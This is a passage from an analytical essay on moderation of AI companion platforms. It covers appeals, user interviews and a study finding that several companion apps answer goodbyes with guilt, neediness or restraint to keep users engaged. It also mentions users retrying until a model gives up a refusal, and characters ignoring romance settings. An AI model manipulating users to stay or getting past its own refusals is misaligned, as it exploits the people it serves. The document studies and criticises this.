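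JanitorAI allows appeals against any moderator's decision, but its process has been awkward. In an October 2025 *FAQ* entry, the company said it was still planning an on-site appeals process and private messages between moderators and users. Creators who had corrected a removed character couldn't republish it and had to make a new one. Another *FAQ* entry says the site's support staff can't reverse bans from its Discord server or Reddit forum, which have separate appeals.

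JanitorAI also explains why it won't discuss individual cases in public. It says a label such as "child exploitation" could affect someone at school or work, and naming the person could invite harassment. It also fears defamation claims and doubts that disclosure would persuade its critics. These are good reasons not to publish a creator's name, but they don't justify giving that creator only a vague explanation in private. Chang and colleagues found users who didn't know why characters or chats had disappeared, or whether the company had hidden their work.

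JanitorAI could show how well its process works while protecting people's privacy by publishing the number of decisions under each rule, the share that moderators reversed, and a few anonymised examples. No character platform seems to publish how often appeals succeed. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether an appeal is a real review or a way to calm people down.

Appeals suit decisions about characters and accounts better than decisions about individual messages. If a filter cuts off a character such as the ship's surgeon Tobias Wren in the middle of an amputation, the user wants another reply within seconds. An appeal two days later is too late for the scene, though it may help the company fix the filter. Reviewing the appeal also requires someone to read the private conversation, so the user should choose how much of it to submit.

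### What sustained users want

Users disagree about whether to blame creators, other users or the company for what a character says. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adults from AI companionship communities on Reddit in November 2025 and asked who should deal with harm from AI companions. The unpaid participants had used companions for between four months and five years, on services including Character.AI, Replika, Nomi, Kindroid and ChatGPT.

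Participants wanted companies to take responsibility when something went wrong. One said that a Nomi companion had developed a sexual fetish that the user didn't want. The user tried advice from Reddit, which didn't stop it, and deleted the companion after two or three weeks. This participant said that when people raised such problems on the company's forums, the lead developer suggested that they must have said something to cause them. Another complained to Replika, which suggested that they had probably tried to get round its restrictions. Only a few participants described responses like these, and the researchers didn't check their accounts with the companies.

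The same group supported new restrictions only conditionally. One participant favoured age limits but objected to giving a name and birth date to Persona, the verification company. Another, who worked with teenagers, expected them to get round any check. A third accepted intervention in cases involving suicide or paedophilia, but not limits that "basically neuter the personality of the AI".

How a service intervened also mattered. One participant felt stigmatised when ChatGPT changed its tone and displayed a badge after they mentioned a feeling. Another preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which did not change the conversation. This is another reason to keep crisis notices outside the story.

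Some participants suspected that companies weren't serious about their own limits. One had pressed a retry button until a model wrote something it had refused several times. A model's replies vary, so this doesn't prove bad faith. If a model refuses a request 70% of the time, there is about an 83% chance that it will comply at least once in five independent attempts. But a company can easily measure how often retries get past a refusal, and could limit them when the subject is serious.

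Eom and colleagues conclude that companies control the system but users are left responsible for dealing with the consequences. The interviews illustrate this well but can't show how common it is. The sample consists of people who stayed involved, and someone who left after a terrible experience might want much stricter rules, as might a parent.

### When the service itself discourages leaving

Even perfect rules for characters would leave out much of what the company decides, such as how the model responds when a user says goodbye, when to send notifications and what behaviour to reward in training.

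De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative and agreed almost every time.

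| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The widely quoted figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app, lowers the average to about 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something they would miss. In about 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion tried to restrain the user, for example by grabbing their arm.

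Luca would also grab the user's arm, and his fans would consider it good writing. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so some of the clinginess may have come from the characters' creators. That can't explain Replika's 31%, because the company designs the basic persona. The researchers don't know whether the behaviour comes from training, the companies' instructions or an unintended side effect, but Flourish shows that an app can avoid it.

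To find out whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages. After the neutral farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The 14-fold increase in engagement refers to the number of messages, while the average time people stayed rose by 82 seconds.

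Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to answer the more forceful ones. Expected enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The experiment covered a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so it can't show the effect of a companion replying this way every night. In three other sets of chatbot conversations, only 12% to 23% included a farewell, though the share was higher in long conversations.

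A final experiment suggests that companies can't rely on complaints to find the problem. Each of 1,137 people saw one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 for a neutral reply, 74 for one in which the character grabbed the user's arm and 70 for a needy plea. The "one more thing" reply, the tactic that kept people longest, averaged 43, which was not significantly different from neutral.

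Chen and Hiniker found that companions put similar pressure on users who weren't saying goodbye. When one student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. While a woman was visiting her boyfriend's city, her Character.AI companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with a person instead of him. A creator can write a jealous character, but only the company can let that character send notifications.

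The researchers plausibly connect these designs to companies' need for revenue, but their evidence is users' accounts and chats, not company documents. Some participants used general assistants such as ChatGPT, where the user's own instructions may have shaped the companion. With only 16 participants, all in AI romances, the study also can't establish how often this happens.

A platform could still require every character to accept a real goodbye. Luca can send a guard after the user's persona when it walks out of his house, but if the user says they are going to bed, the character should let them go. The operator can check this with the researchers' method, by sending a few hundred goodbyes each month and publishing the failure rate.

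### Who should decide what

| Decision | Who should make it | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised minors | The platform, for everyone | No user's preference justifies this material, and the harm can extend beyond the user | A cautious test excludes some adults who look young |
| Response to a user in danger | The platform, for everyone | People can't be expected to configure help before they need it | False alarms interrupt fiction and can feel like punishment |
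| Goodbyes, notifications and other pressure to stay | The platform, with outside tests | Creators can't control it, and users may not notice it | The company earns money from the behaviour it has to stop |
| Who counts as an adult | The platform, with an easy appeal | Adult choices mean little if a child can make them | Checks cost adults privacy and still miss some children |
| Fictional violence | Each adult, starting from a mild setting | The same scene can thrill one person and upset another | Heavy users may choose what makes them feel worse |
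| Romance and sex between adults | Each adult, separately for each character | Someone may want romance with Luca but not with Wren | Models drift towards romance whatever the user chose |
| Tags and warnings | Creators, with corrections by moderators | The creator knows what they wrote | Creators can't label what the model adds, and may hide a tag that costs them readers |
| Genre conventions, such as what a tag means | Communities of creators and users | They know the genre and its vocabulary | Established members may impose their taste on newcomers |

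Communities should be able to decide what "slow burn" means, but not whether a sexualised 15-year-old is acceptable in their genre. JanitorAI already separates these kinds of decision. Its *Characters & Personas* allows torture in a fictional story with a clear context but always prohibits underage personas. The site also warns creators that its adult label doesn't permit banned content.

Letting adults set their own limits on violence is harder to defend when the person choosing is unwell. Mild default settings, a delay before users can loosen sensitive ones, and a crisis response that nobody can turn off would address part of the problem without the platform banning dark fiction. Asking users what they intend could help with borderline scenes, but their answers shouldn't override the platform's fixed rules.

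Critics can also object that delegation lets companies avoid responsibility. A platform could give users 40 settings and then blame them for choosing the wrong ones, or make creators responsible for a model they can't inspect. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that some companion and role-play platforms attracted young users with characters built around incest, bullying, coercion and self-harm. Such a company could describe its failure to moderate as respect for creators' freedom and users' choices.

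The objection is a good reason to put conditions on delegation. The company should let people make a decision only if it also gives them a tool that works, and it should remain responsible for that tool, whatever a court says about liability. If a user turns off romance and a character kisses her anyway, the company is at fault, even if she was friendly to the character.

Operators can also test this by running sample conversations with romance turned off and counting the replies that ignore the setting. As with filters, small failure rates add up. At 0.5%, a user who receives 200 replies in an evening would get one unwanted advance on average. Until operators can reduce that rate, they should tell users that the setting is unreliable and give them a button that stops the scene immediately.
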